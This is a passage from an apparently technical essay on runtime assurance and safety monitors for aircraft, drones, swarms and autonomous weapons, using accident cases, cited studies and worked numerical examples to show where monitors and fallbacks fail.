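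Suppose each switch adds a 1-degree correction that fades at a steady rate over four seconds. Six switches at half-second intervals, all adding in the same direction, leave a total of about 4.1 degrees just after the last one. In the accident, the estimated angle of attack came to differ from the actual one by more than 40 degrees.

The flight control software therefore moved the control surfaces for the wrong flight conditions. The pilot selected full afterburner, but the left wing dropped and the aircraft went out of control. He ejected about 200 feet above the ground, nine seconds after entering the wake, and suffered minor injuries.

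Investigators found that the flight control system, the air data hardware and its embedded software had worked as designed. The board's president named air data errors as the cause and the pilot's spacing as a significant contributing factor. In a simulator, investigators excluded the left probe's data and repeatedly interrupted the right probe's. The simulator could not reproduce the wake, but the simulated aircraft still went out of control on every attempt. This supports the explanation that the switching, not the physical force of the wake, made the aircraft uncontrollable.

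F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours and regularly encountered wakes, but the Air Force knew of no earlier case in which a wake had such an effect on the air data system. Testing each sensor separately would probably not have revealed the problem, because it required an unusual sequence of exclusions and recoveries. The software was alternating between sources of data, much as a system can chatter between two controllers. A minimum time between switches, or a cap on the total correction, might have prevented the build-up. Either would have needed its own checks, since an aircraft that waits too long to change sources keeps using bad data.

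The Hill accident also shows why a separate backup controller may not be enough. If a backup had commanded a recovery through the same flight control software, that software would have used the same wrong angle of attack to carry out the command. The backup would have needed its own state estimate and a way to move the control surfaces that did not depend on the faulty estimate.

### The F-35 at Eielson: sensors that indicated the ground

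An F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 after a different kind of measurement error. According to the Air Force's accident investigation, water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen, jamming the nose wheel at an angle. The pilot made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten it. After the second, ice prevented the main landing gear struts from extending fully, so the weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight control software switched to its on-ground mode while the aircraft was flying. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft and ejected safely.

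The software had to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, but the landing gear sensors gave only indirect evidence. This evidence is normally reliable because the struts extend after take-off. The ice made strut position an unreliable indicator on both sides, so comparing the left and right sensors would not have revealed the error. Airspeed and height measurements could have revealed it if the software gave them enough weight.

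A monitor that turns itself off during landing faces the same risk. If it recognised a landing only by the compression of the landing gear struts, ice that kept them compressed could turn the monitor off in flight. In the terms of *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, the designers would have to include flying with compressed struts among the possible situations. They would then need another measurement to distinguish that situation from standing on a runway.

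### When a monitor has to recognise objects

A monitor for ground collisions can avoid much of this difficulty by looking up hills on a stored map, because hills do not move. The machine has to find other vehicles, people and unmapped obstacles while it is travelling. Cameras are useful for this, but an image is a grid of brightness values that does not directly give the positions of objects, so designers commonly use a neural network to find them. The test *v*² ≤ 20*d* is still simple, but *d* then comes from a component that nobody can fully verify.

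In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby favour surrounding AI with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible. But they argue that in many physical systems it is hard to build a guard that can perceive its surroundings without AI. Designers then need some assurance of the AI components as well as the guards. To reduce how much designers have to trust those components, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as diverse systems and very narrowly defined operating conditions.

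If the objection is right, then when a neural network supplies the monitor's information, runtime assurance only moves the need for verification from the controller to the perception system. This can still be an improvement, because a claim such as "the network detects every obstacle in this area" is narrower than a claim about everything an aircraft might do, although the narrower claim can be just as hard to prove.

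*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same division in an example that pairs a learned sensor with a conventional guard. It keeps machine learning out of the guard because the guard needs higher assurance than the sensor, and learned parts could make its behaviour unverifiable. It also requires the safety argument to address the case where the sensor and guard rely on similar input data. A conventional guard cannot correct for missing information if it receives the same incomplete data as the sensor.

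### Learned taxiing

Keeping an aircraft on a runway is a small enough task to show the difference between controlling a machine and knowing its state. A learned system can use a camera to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error, and steer to reduce it. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) states the safety requirement for one such aircraft as

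|CTE| < 2 m,

where CTE is the true cross-track error. The requirement does not cover obstacles on the runway, which need a separate one.

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline. It is 2.5 metres away, but the network estimates 0.5 metres. A monitor that checks the network's estimate calculates a margin of 1.5 metres and allows the aircraft to continue, although it has already broken the limit. A monitor with a separate position sensor accurate to within 0.8 metres can guarantee the limit only if it intervenes by the time that sensor reads 1.2 metres. It must intervene at a lower reading if the aircraft could move further sideways before it responds.

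Learned taxiing became an early test case for runtime assurance. Miller and colleagues cite a study of it by Cofer, Amundson and others, and a flight test in which Cofer's team used runtime assurance with a collision avoidance network. The backup manoeuvre is simpler in taxiing than in flight, because a slow aircraft on a runway can usually stop. The main difficulty is finding an independent measurement good enough for the monitor to detect a problem in time.

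### Perception Simplex: checking a network with laser ranging

A direct reply to Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is that a monitor may not need to perceive everything the network does. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), funded in part by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, applies this idea to collision avoidance in road vehicles. A learned system interprets the surroundings and drives the vehicle, while a conventional safety layer checks only whether there is an obstacle, without identifying it.

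The safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. A geometric algorithm groups nearby reflections into objects, and its behaviour is simple enough to analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarise the result as a rule: the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*.

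The numbers *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The required height increases with distance, so a low obstacle has to be closer before detection is certain. The safety layer stops the vehicle if it detects an obstacle that the learned system has missed.

This rule also limits the vehicle's speed, because the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. The table assumes *k* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1 metres and the running example's brakes. The last column adds the worst-case delay from a lidar that scans twice a second, which occurs when the obstacle comes into range just after a scan.

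| Obstacle height (m) | Guaranteed detection distance (m) | Safe speed with continuous detection (m/s) | Safe speed with two scans a second (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 90 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 190 | 61.6 | 56.8 |

At 60 metres a second, the vehicle could rely on detecting an obstacle 2 metres high if detection were continuous, but not if the sensor scanned twice a second. It would then have to drive more slowly or use a better sensor. A designer can calculate this before the vehicle moves, but not from a network's average success rate.

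Perception Simplex answers the objection only for tasks where simpler sensing can find every relevant danger. Its guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, not what kind of object it is, so it would not help if safety depended on telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary, although the guarantee still holds if they are moving away. *Synergistic Simplex* describes crossing or adversarial traffic as an open problem, and both are ordinary in air combat.

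Both systems also assume that the sensors work. A safety layer that uses a different algorithm from the network protects against the network misinterpreting good lidar data, but if the lidar fails to register a wall, both may miss it. Designers could use a separate sensor of another type, such as radar, but it would need its own guarantee of what it can detect.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the monitor use the network

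A vehicle that stopped for every detected obstacle would be hard to use, since some obstacles, such as a parked car in the next lane, may need no response. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore passes information in both directions between the learned system and the safety layer.

When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limits that the action would break and requests another. If the new action passes the safety check, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action. The proof does not include the time this exchange takes, which would have to end while the backup could still keep the vehicle safe.

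The safety layer takes its estimate of where the lanes are from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further away. Runtime assurance normally does not allow unverified information like this into the safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues allow the monitor to use information from a learned function if that function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives information from it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. They prohibit the monitor from using a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that function could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor that checks it.

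Their probability model has three numbers. *f*₁ is the chance that a lane detection fault leads to an unsafe action by itself, and *f*₂ is the same chance for an obstacle detection fault. *f*₃ is the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors are faulty, the chance of an unsafe action in Synergistic Simplex is

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

The table gives the model's results with all three numbers set to 50 per cent.

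| Faulty function | Learned system alone (%) | Perception Simplex (%) | Synergistic Simplex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |

Using the lane estimate preserves the guarantee against obstacle detection faults as long as the estimate is correct. If obstacle detection and lane estimation both fail, the new system is riskier than Perception Simplex because the safety layer may place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and accept it in exchange for fewer unnecessary interventions.

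Whether this is a good trade depends on how often both functions fail together. Suppose each fails in one in 1,000 situations. If the failures are independent, the additional risk of 12.5 percentage points leads to an unsafe action in one in 8 million situations. If half of each function's failures come from glare that affects both, they fail together in at least one in 2,000 situations, and the additional risk leads to an unsafe action in about one in 16,000, or 500 times as often.

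This can happen even when the system meets the condition that neither function feeds the other. In the simulated system, one network produces both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues argue that safe driving requires correct lane detection anyway, much as it requires working brakes. This is reasonable, but a vehicle that has drifted slightly out of its lane might still avoid an obstacle if its safety layer brakes.

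The researchers report that the approach improves performance and makes the safety layer less conservative. The main simulations used parked obstacles in clear daylight, without other traffic. The researchers hid an obstacle from the learned detector, in the vehicle's lane in one experiment and in the adjacent lane in another. They tested the exchange of limits separately, in a different simulator, because the driving network could not accept the limits. These tests can show whether the safety layer catches the chosen detection errors, but not how often bad weather or a damaged sensor would mislead both layers.

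### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to use the network's output but watch for signs that it may be unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from those in the network's training data. A network that processes images, for example, converts each one into a list of numbers. The detector can measure the distance between that list and the nearest lists from training images, and flag the image if the distance is above a threshold.

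A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs does not reliably detect wrong outputs. A network trained on dry runways may correctly find the centreline of a wet one, and it may also misread a dry runway that looks much like its training images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments on widely used datasets, very good detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety.

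An invented test of 1,000 images shows how this can happen.

| Type of image | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 870 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags all 100 unfamiliar images and none of the others. But it misses 30 of the network's 70 errors (43 per cent), which occur on familiar images, and discards 60 correct outputs on unfamiliar ones. A detector that was worse at recognising unfamiliar images could prevent more accidents if it flagged more of the errors.

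Testing for wrong outputs is more relevant, but it needs images with known right answers, including images of the situations that cause errors. Designers also have to consider which errors matter, because a score that counts all errors equally is a poor measure of safety. For the approaching vehicle, a distance estimate 10 metres too short causes unnecessary braking, while one 10 metres too long can cause a collision.

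*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) uses both kinds of check for automated driving. A situation monitor tests whether the vehicle's surroundings match those the designers considered during development, and a function monitor looks for critical deviations in the perception system's behavior. Using both could catch more problems than either alone, but it could also produce more false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) brings together different monitoring approaches for aircraft that land using vision.

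A detector with apparently good error rates can still be hard to use. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of wrong outputs and 1 per cent of correct ones, and the network is wrong on one image in 10,000. In a million images, the detector catches 95 of the 100 errors but also flags 9,999 correct outputs, or about 105 false alarms for each error it catches. At ten images a second, that is about six false alarms a minute. Requiring several flagged images in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would delay the response and help less if the harmless feature that triggered the detector stayed in view.

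These percentages also come from a particular set of test images. If the aircraft later operates in smoke or meets an unfamiliar type of camouflage, the detector may miss a larger share of errors. The detector is meant to identify situations unlike those in the tests, but its miss rate is least certain in those situations.

A correct alarm does not supply the missing measurement either. Seven seconds before the pilot ejected, the F-35 at Hill warned him that its air data was degraded, but the flight control software continued to use a false estimate. A ground vehicle can still brake if it can no longer measure its distance from a wall, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and without reliable attitude or height measurements it may be unable to determine which manoeuvre would take it away from the ground.

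## When no safe manoeuvre exists or an enemy provokes the fallback

Suppose damage cuts the example vehicle's braking from 10 to 8 m/s², and the monitor has no information about the damage. As before, the monitor allows one cycle of full acceleration, then commands full braking at 61 metres a second, 193.95 metres from the wall. But the damaged vehicle needs about 233 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 25 metres a second. The sensors were accurate this time, but the proof assumed that the vehicle could still brake at 10 m/s².

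Reporting the damage to the monitor at 200 metres would not have prevented the collision, because the vehicle already needed 225 metres to stop from 60 metres a second. Damage can shrink the safe set so suddenly that the vehicle is outside it before any controller can respond.

### Damage, ice and extra weight

Aircraft can change in similar ways. The F-16's ground collision recovery assumes a 5g pull. An aircraft whose limit is normally 5g can pull only 4g if ice on the wings cuts their maximum lift by a fifth, or if a payload missing from the model adds a quarter to the weight. In a 60-degree dive at 200 metres a second, this raises the height lost in the pull-up from 480 to about 630 metres. The extra 150 metres or so is more than half of the 260 metres that the 1.5-second nuisance criterion leaves for all errors combined.

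Haroon and colleagues tested their monitors in simulations where a system's true mass differed from its modelled mass. When a pendulum had 30 per cent less mass than modelled, it swung faster than the monitor predicted, and the monitor overrode the controller on about 30 per cent of steps. With 30 per cent more mass than modelled, it did so on about 5 per cent. A drone with the same errors needed overrides on at most 0.2 per cent of steps, which Haroon and colleagues attribute to its larger safety margin of 9 degrees, compared with 1.9 for the pendulum.

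### What margins and learning can recover

Designers can allow for damage as they do for worn brakes, by assuming the weakest braking they expect. If they assume 8 m/s², the monitor has to intervene about 225 metres from the wall instead of 180 on every approach, even though the brakes are nearly always sound. Damage that cut braking to 5 m/s² would still cause a collision.

Another approach is to update the model during operation. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known range for each uncertain quantity, such as an aircraft's mass. Its filter estimates the quantity from recorded motion, simulates the backup using the estimate, and tightens the safety limits to allow for the largest remaining error. If the vehicle's braking could be anywhere from 6 to 10 m/s², the filter must at first allow 300 metres to stop from 60 m/s.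 Once it has narrowed the range to between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², 240 metres is enough.

The range narrows only if the vehicle's motion contains information about the brakes. A vehicle that always accelerates until the last safe moment provides none, so the monitor would detect the damage too late. A short braking test at 400 metres would reveal the damage, but it would interrupt the primary controller when there was no danger. The method also assumes that the unknown quantity stays constant. If damage occurs after the filter has narrowed the range, the new value may lie outside it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

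Daş and colleagues give a general upper bound on how far the real backup manoeuvre could depart from the simulated one. The bound grows exponentially with the manoeuvre's duration. For an error of 0.5 m/s² in the vehicle's braking, it is about 200 metres after six seconds, although the true position error is at most 9 metres. They present it as one possible bound, and a designer would need a tighter one for this vehicle.

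Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, used a neural network to learn the difference between the model and the real machine, which let a 38-gram drone keep a safe distance from an obstacle in a wind of 18 kilometres an hour. In physical experiments in *Neural Barriers* (2026), however, a filter that learned only during operation took about 35 seconds to predict the disturbance closely. A vehicle moving at 60 metres a second would travel 2.1 kilometres in that time. The lowest safety margins for two versions of the filter were −0.23 and −0.01, so both broke the limit slightly. An earlier adaptive filter did worse when conditions changed drastically.

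Some filters try to bring an aircraft back within a limit after it exceeds it. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes simulations in which errors in the aircraft model caused the aircraft to leave the safe set under an ordinary filter. It also left the safe set under an extended version, but that filter then steered it back. This is useful for limits that an aircraft can briefly exceed without harm, such as a cautious limit on its angle of attack, but not for preventing a collision with the ground, where the first violation may destroy the aircraft.

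Filtering can also make an aircraft less tolerant of errors in the model. Engineers normally design flight controls to stay stable even if the aircraft responds somewhat more strongly than predicted (the gain margin) or somewhat later (the phase margin). In a pitch-control example in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a safety filter left both margins unchanged while inactive but reduced them to zero while correcting commands. A model error that was harmless in normal flight could therefore make the aircraft unstable near its limits.

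### No safe place to wait

Even with a perfect model, the backup controller needs a backup set it can reach, and civil designs usually assume that this set stays safe. For a fast fixed-wing swarm, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect, which would give people time to intervene. At 200 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, each circle would have a radius of about 7 kilometres. Fifteen of them at the same height would cover more than 2,350 square kilometres.

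In combat, the enemy can make a loiter circle unsafe. Suppose an aircraft loiters 20 kilometres beyond the reach of a missile on a truck. If the truck drives towards the circle at 60 kilometres an hour, the nearest part of the circle comes within reach after 20 minutes. The monitor could treat the circle as safe for only 20 minutes and require another safe option before then, but this gives up the guarantee that the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. It also requires knowing where the truck is.

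Other standard backups have similar problems. Climbing away from terrain can expose an aircraft to radar. Returning home can leave a crewed wingman without support, and even a short evasive manoeuvre can make the aircraft miss its chance to complete the mission. Hobbs and colleagues call an intervention innocuous if it has no unacceptable effect on the wider system, and viable if it leaves a safe action available later. In combat, a climb may be viable with respect to terrain but not innocuous.

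Limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted state. Suppose one limit requires an aircraft to stay at least 100 metres above the ground, while another requires it to stay below 90 metres to remain out of a missile's reach. If the designers know about the missile beforehand, they can calculate a safe set for both limits together, and the monitor can turn the aircraft away before it enters the area. If the missile is discovered when the aircraft is already there, the monitor has to break one of the limits.

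*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a flight test on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in which the system blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The backup's share rose from zero to one as the aircraft approached the edge of the safe set. In a vehicle, for example, equal shares of full acceleration and full braking would keep the speed constant. The system enforced known limits on g-forces, altitude and airspace boundaries, separately and in combination.

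The team tested 14 scenarios in five flights, and the system kept the aircraft within all the limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is much more direct evidence for runtime assurance on a fighter than the X-62A's dogfights and intercepts. But the pilot acted as a bad primary controller, and the tests did not cover an enemy, who can also change which places are safe.

### Choosing which limit to break

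When every command breaks a limit, a filter can choose the one that breaks the limits least. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for simulated drones. If a drone cannot keep the required separation from all its neighbours, the filter relaxes those separation limits equally, by the smallest amount that makes a command possible. It never relaxes the limits that keep drones away from walls.

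The smallest violation may not cause the least harm. In the earlier example with another vehicle close behind, the wall condition required braking of at least 6.67 m/s², while the condition for the following vehicle allowed at most 5 m/s². Relaxing both equally gives 5.83 m/s². If the front vehicle held that braking from 200 metres, it would hit the wall at about 36 metres a second, and the follower might hit it too. Full braking would violate the following-vehicle condition by more but would probably do less damage. A follower 5 metres behind, braking at 5 m/s², would hit the front vehicle at a relative speed of only about 7 metres a second.

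A designer can rank the limits, as with conflicting monitors. Mikołajczyk and colleagues, for example, rank avoiding walls above avoiding drones. Alternatively, the designer can estimate the harm from breaking each limit and minimise the expected total. This could distinguish a light collision from a fatal one, but it needs probabilities and a way to compare different harms. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing an uncrewed aircraft might be preferable to a 1 per cent chance of hitting a crewed one. Someone has to decide whether that preference is right, because a proof can show only that the filter follows it.

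### Losing the link

An uncrewed aircraft also needs a fallback for when jamming, terrain or a broken radio cuts off contact with its operator. Designers usually choose among four responses.

| Response | What has to be true | Possible cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft can navigate, and the route is still safe | The mission, and exposure on the way back |
| Loiter | The link is likely to recover before fuel runs out | Time spent in a predictable place |
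| Continue | Someone has approved the rest of the mission in advance | Nobody can correct or recall the aircraft |
| Land | Suitable ground is within reach | Loss or capture of the aircraft |

The best response to a lost link can change during a flight. Landing may be sensible over friendly territory, but not 10 minutes later over enemy territory. The designer also has to decide how long the aircraft should wait before it treats the link as lost. A short wait makes the aircraft abandon missions over brief interruptions, but during a 30-second wait, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers 6 kilometres without supervision.

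In two American incidents, an uncrewed aircraft lost contact with its operators and did not return as planned. In September 2009, the Air Force shot down its own MQ-9 Reaper over northern Afghanistan after operators lost control of it and it flew towards the border. In August 2010, a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test in Maryland and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the helicopter from following its return procedure, the planned fallback for a lost link. Neither case is known to have involved jamming.

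### Golden Horde's fail-safe location

A glide bomb cannot loiter or return, so its fallback must specify where it will come down. On 15 December 2020, the US Air Force tested two modified Small Diameter Bombs in Golden Horde, a programme to develop weapons that work together. According to AFRL, after an F-16 released the bombs, they established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using rules loaded before the flight, they determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target and identified two others.

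The bombs then hit a preset fail-safe location instead of those targets. AFRL said the bombs did communicate with each other, but an "improper weapon software load" kept the collaborative software's guidance commands from reaching the weapons' navigation system. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called the test a partial success and instead described the fault as a failure to communicate target updates between the weapons.

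The jammer was therefore part of the test but did not cause the fallback. The result shows that a default location can limit the consequences of a software error, provided the location is clear when the weapon arrives. It does not show that a monitor detected the error and took control, because the bombs may have kept their original coordinates when no new ones arrived. The fail-safe location also does not address whether the software had chosen acceptable targets.

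The Air Force continued the tests, and AFRL (2021) reported a successful flight with four weapons on 19 February. In the final test on 25 May, two F-16s released six weapons, and AFRL (2021) said the programme met its three objectives.

### When an opponent triggers the fallback

Designers make fallbacks predictable so that engineers can verify them and people can trust them. But an opponent who can trigger a fallback may be able to stop a mission without damaging the aircraft or defeating its learned controller. This can happen even when the monitor, the backup and the proof are all correct, because the safe response is to stop doing the task.

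Suppose a fallback ends one training mission in 100, but an opponent can trigger it in half of all combat missions. Half the combat missions then fail, though the fleet may break no safety limit and lose no aircraft. A safety record based only on collisions would look excellent. The training rate also does not predict the combat rate, because an opponent can choose when to trigger the fallback.

Designers can make each intervention less disruptive to the mission. A recovery controller disrupts it less than a backup that sends the aircraft home, and a safety filter may disrupt it even less. Having several verified backups makes the response less predictable, but each one needs its own proof, and friendly pilots nearby need to know what the aircraft might do.

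Designers could make the monitor slower to intervene, but the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends partly on how common each is, which an opponent can change. They therefore have to assess interrupted missions as well as accidents, and test the fallback against both random faults and people trying to exploit it.

### When every vehicle evades at once

Vehicles in a group can also endanger each other through their fallbacks. Suppose two drones are flying head-on, and each monitor calculates that a 10-metre sidestep will avoid a collision if the other drone holds its course. If one drone moves to its left and the other to its right, they move to the same side and may still collide, because neither held its course as the other's monitor had assumed.

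One solution is a central monitor that checks all commands together, but a swarm may be too spread out to communicate with it reliably. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead give each vehicle its own primary controller, monitor and backup. They split the safety condition for each pair of neighbours in half, with one half for each vehicle. If both vehicles satisfy their halves, the pair satisfies the whole condition, and neither needs to know the other's plans.

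For two vehicles that can each brake at *a*, the minimum safe distance is

*d*_min + (Δ*v*)²/4*a*,

where *d*_min is the required separation and Δ*v* is the speed at which they are closing. If two vehicles approach each other at 30 metres a second each and can both brake at 10 m/s², they need 90 metres plus the required separation. If only one responds, it needs 180 metres instead of 90, and has to end up reversing at 30 metres a second to stay ahead of the other. The guarantee therefore depends on every vehicle running the system, so it does not cover an enemy aircraft or a friendly one with a broken backup.

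Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 robots moving as a flock for 50 seconds. The primary controller made each robot stay near its neighbours and match their speed, but it did not guarantee a safe distance between them. Without the monitors, robots came too close to each other several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the monitors, every pair kept the required distance and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The backups controlled the robots for an average of only 2.47 per cent of the time. These figures come from one pair of simulations with the same starting positions.

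The robots did not exchange plans, but each one needed accurate positions and speeds for every neighbour within 4 units. Two robots approaching head-on at top speed had to start braking when they were 3.25 units apart to stay at least 2 units apart. They were closing at 5 units a second, so if they first detected each other at 4 units, they had 0.15 seconds before they had to brake. The monitors ran every 0.1 seconds, so the robots could not safely miss two updates in a row.

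The theorem also requires each backup to find a command that satisfies its half of every shared condition, but a robot with neighbours closing in from several sides may have no such command. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) states a similar condition explicitly. It proves that drones will not collide even if others are destroyed or join the swarm, as long as new drones appear far enough away and every drone's filter can always find a permitted move.

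### Late and missing messages

Drones that rely on radio for information about their neighbours may receive it too late. In simulations by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, drones took 5-millisecond turns on a shared channel, so with 100 drones a position could be half a second old. Each drone could fly at 8 metres a second, so two could move up to 8 metres relative to each other in that time, but the safety margin allowed for an error of only 0.4 metres.

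Mikołajczyk and colleagues varied the length of each messaging turn while keeping the number of drones fixed, to separate the effect of delay from that of crowding. Swarms of 25 drones flew without collisions when a full round of messages took up to 175 milliseconds. For 100 drones, the limit was 125 milliseconds, and it fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds when measurement errors persisted for a whole round. Without the delay, no swarm had collisions.

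A wider safety margin caused more collisions where the drones had to pass through a narrow gap, probably because fewer could fit through at the larger spacing. Predicting each neighbour's current position from its last few messages worked better. Simply assuming constant velocity let the swarm tolerate delays 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. Below the original delay limit, however, prediction errors caused additional collisions, so the swarm should use prediction only when the delay is long enough to need it. The simulated drones could change velocity instantly, so they could avoid collisions more easily than real ones could.

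Messages can also fail to arrive. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of eight drones. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the states it might reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone's box overlapped one it received, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station cleared it to continue.

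The drones received only about 60 per cent of the expected messages. When a drone missed a neighbour's message, it did not check for a collision with that neighbour in that cycle. Even so, the system detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. If the 140 attempts were independent, the true rate of missed collisions could still be as high as about 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They were probably not fully independent, because the ground station sent all the drones to the same point at once.

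Phillips and colleagues calculate that if each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of five will arrive. This assumes the losses are independent, but jamming or a hill between two drones could block all five.

Their formula for the interval between messages also appears to contain a sign error. It adds the radio delay to the look-ahead time before dividing by four, but their derivation requires subtracting it. With a look-ahead of four seconds and a delay of half a second, the printed formula allows 1.125 seconds between messages instead of 0.875. The test drones sent messages more often than either figure requires. Even with the corrected formula, the fifth message can arrive as late as the moment of collision, so a designer would have to add time for braking.

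A rule that made a drone brake whenever it failed to hear from a neighbour would look safer, but would almost never let the drone move if many messages were lost. If 40 per cent are lost independently, a drone with seven neighbours hears from all of them in only about 3 per cent of cycles. Even if it braked only after losing five messages in a row from the same neighbour, it would brake in about 7 per cent of cycles. Either version would also let an opponent stop the swarm by interrupting its radio. Under the rule Phillips and colleagues used, the same interruption would leave the drones moving without a collision check.

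The ground station sent its clearance over a separate long-range radio, so it could release hovering drones even if the network between the drones failed. If the radio link failed too, the drones would need another rule for ending the hover before their batteries ran out.

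## Harmful decisions that break no flight-safety limit

Suppose a drone has accurate sensors, an undamaged airframe and a working backup. Its orders are to attack trucks carrying rocket launchers inside a box 20 kilometres on each side until 16:00, and to hit nothing within 500 metres of a hospital. At 14:30 its neural network misclassifies an ambulance with a ladder on the roof as a launcher truck. The ambulance is 900 metres from the hospital and driving towards it at 15 metres a second. The drone's missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, so it would hit the ambulance 600 metres from the hospital.

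| Check | Limit | When the drone fires |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the ground | At least 300 m | 900 m |
| Distance to other aircraft | At least 500 m | 3 km |
| Position | Inside the box | 4 km inside |
| Time | Before 16:00 | 14:30 |
| Impact point to hospital | At least 500 m | 600 m |

The drone passes every check, so the monitor lets it fire. Every number in the table would have been the same if the vehicle had been a launcher truck on the same road at the same speed, so a monitor with only these numbers must allow both attacks or refuse both.

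Hobbs and colleagues define safety broadly, as freedom from conditions that could lead to an unacceptable loss, including loss of life or a failed mission. But their mathematics covers only limits on the machine's state, such as its position and speed. A designer could add a variable that equals 1 if the target is protected and 0 if it is not, and forbid firing unless it equals 0. That rule is easy to write, but the variable's value is hard to determine because it depends on what the target is, not on how the drone moves.

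### Which military rules a monitor can check

Military orders contain many rules besides flight-safety limits. Some refer to quantities a drone can measure, while others refer to what people are doing, what they intend or why the attack matters.

| Rule | What the monitor must know | Can it measure this? |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic boundary | The drone's position and the impact point | Yes |
| Time limit | The time of impact | Yes |
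| No-strike coordinates | The impact point and a current list | Yes, for places on the list |
| Target identity | What the object is | Only through a classifier |
| Hostile intent | What people are about to do | No, it must infer this from behaviour |
| Surrender | Whether people have stopped fighting | No, it must infer this from behaviour |
| Proportionality | Civilian harm and military advantage | Harm roughly, advantage no |
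| Fit with the commander's plan | Whether the reasons for attacking still hold | No, unless someone reports a change |

Even for measurable rules, the monitor has to check where the missile will land, not just where the drone is, and allow for the target's movement before impact. If the missile in the example took 30 seconds instead of 20, the ambulance would be only 450 metres from the hospital at impact, and the monitor would block the attack. This would save the ambulance only by luck, because the rule protects the hospital. A list of coordinates cannot protect something that moves, or a clinic that opened after the list was made.

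The other rules are harder because the same observation can have several meanings. A person who raises their hands and walks towards a soldier may be surrendering or asking for help. The law of war normally protects ambulances, but an ambulance can lose that protection if fighters use it to attack, so correctly identifying the vehicle does not always show whether it is protected.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander can set a cap on expected civilian deaths, and a monitor can check an estimate against it. But destroying a launcher that is about to fire at a town brings a much larger military advantage than destroying one that has run out of rockets, and the two may look identical from the air. The commander's plan can also change during the flight. If a local ceasefire begins at 14:20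 and the drone's radio link is down, an attack at 14:30 still satisfies the time limit in its orders.

### Adding a second classifier

A designer can give the monitor its own classifier to check the target. Suppose the first network recognises 95 per cent of launcher trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for them. If the box contains 10 launcher trucks and 990 other vehicles, the network will propose attacks on an average of 9.5 launcher trucks and 9.9 other vehicles. More than half of its proposed targets will be wrong, because other vehicles outnumber launcher trucks 99 to 1.

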